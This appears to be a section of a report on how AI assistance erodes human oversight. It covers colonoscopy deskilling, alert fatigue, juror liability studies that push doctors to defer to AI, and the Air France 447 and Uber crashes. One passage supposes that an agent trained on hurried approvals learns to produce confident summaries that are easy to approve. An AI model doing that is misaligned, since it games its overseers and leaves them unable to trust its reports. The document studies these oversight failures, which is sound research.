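Using an AI system may cause overseers to lose their ability to recognise errors. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

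| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' detection rate without AI was six percentage points lower after the AI was introduced than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The examination date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors could not have caused the drop by reserving the AI for harder patients.

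Critics have pointed out that this was an observational study and that other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The last row of the table shows that even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than before it was introduced, which suggests that something besides dependence on the AI had changed.

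Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for years. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively. A hospital would need to know which happened, because doctors who have lost the skill need practice, while those who were only searching less actively may recover as soon as they pay attention again.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly, in a position paper on AI agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent also has her own work to finish. She has to approve one request after another while keeping track of the agent's plans, tools and reports, which it produces faster than she can read them. Over time, she does less of the underlying work herself and loses practice in the judgments her approvals depend on. If developers treat her hasty approvals as evidence of success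 and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions they must authorise. It adds that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The records support parts of each position. Anthropic's experienced users did develop a different way of supervising, but its testers missed more dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The testers' results are evidence of fatigue or habit over about an hour of work, but they provide little evidence about whether people lose expertise over years. As for the training loop, the reward model in the study of Claude conversations did not push answers strongly in either direction.

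Mitchell and colleagues suggest detecting failing attention in an overseer by checking whether she takes longer over complicated work than simple work, and whether she still asks for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that an employer could turn such monitoring into surveillance. People might also learn to leave a page open for longer without reading it.

### Workload

Long sessions and queues wear down attention, but the number of decisions may matter more than the number of hours. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in their patients' electronic records. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a consultation. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Ancker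 and colleagues found no effect of workload itself, and did not find that clinicians gradually lost interest in newly introduced reminders.

These clinicians rejected the software's output when they were overloaded, and Claude Code's testers, faced with a long series of requests, approved nearly all of them. Both groups did what got them back to their own work fastest. A hospital that wants its doctors to question more labels should therefore consider which action its software makes easiest. If changing a label takes six clicks and accepting it takes one, doctors will override fewer labels when they are busy. If a warning pops up on every scan, busy doctors may learn to dismiss warnings.

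Asking people to make fewer decisions might help in both cases, provided the decisions that remain are well chosen. Removing 90% of warnings at random would also remove about 90% of the useful ones.

### Legal risk for those who disagree

A doctor who notices an error may not correct it if she expects to be penalized for doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experiments in which mock jurors judged malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of the jurors sided with the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that only half did so when the AI had also missed the bleed. In a second case, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, and 78.7% of the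 jurors sided with the patient when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist.

The radiologist made the same mistake with the same result in each version, and only the AI's answer changed. Jurors could still reasonably judge the versions differently, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence that a radiologist without a warning never had. But jurors only see cases where a radiologist's disagreement with the AI ended badly. If she removes a false "bleed" label and spares a patient an unnecessary scan, nobody sues.

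This gives her a personal reason to let "bleed" labels stand. She may lose a lawsuit if she wrongly removes one, whereas wrongly keeping one means another scan and some anxious hours for the patient but no legal risk for her. Even without the legal risk, she should need strong evidence to remove a label, because missing a bleed is much worse than a false alarm. But fear of a lawsuit may make her more cautious than the patient's interests justify, so that she keeps labels she is almost certain are wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that radiologists will order needless follow-up scans.

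In an older experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and whose decision then caused harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable when the physicians reject an AI's advice. Its own trial extended the question to legal systems in which court-appointed experts determine liability.

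All of these participants judged invented cases, and none of the experiments measured whether the risk changes what doctors do. However, *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a lawyer could later find every label that a doctor rejected.

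Some measures reduced how often mock jurors blamed the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often it wrongly reported that nothing was there cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. In a later experiment by the same team, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. A second reading takes time, and it protects the doctor in court whether or not it helps her find more bleeds.

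Bettelheim also reports that the American Medical Association has asked for laws that shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would protect a doctor who followed bad advice but, depending on its wording, might not protect one who rejected good advice. Deferring to the AI would then be even safer for doctors than overriding it.

### Two fatal accidents

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots at the controls had full authority over the aircraft. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air-accident investigation agency, one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots can usually recover from a high-altitude stall by lowering the nose, but the crew did not do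 this for long enough. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing 228 people.

The pilots knew at once that something was wrong, but they never identified the stall, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated it as invalid, and it returned when a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to bring the problem back. According to the BEA, neither co-pilot had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They had the authority to act and a few minutes to do it, but they could not interpret what they saw, and their task was much harder than rejecting a wrong label.

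In the second accident, on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel and could have braked or steered at any moment. The National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at her phone and looked back at the road about one second before the impact.

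The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had the authority to intervene, but she was looking at her phone, and by the time she looked up it was too late. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation predictably causes. Managers could have reviewed video of their operators but rarely did. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, so nobody else was there to notice that she was not watching.
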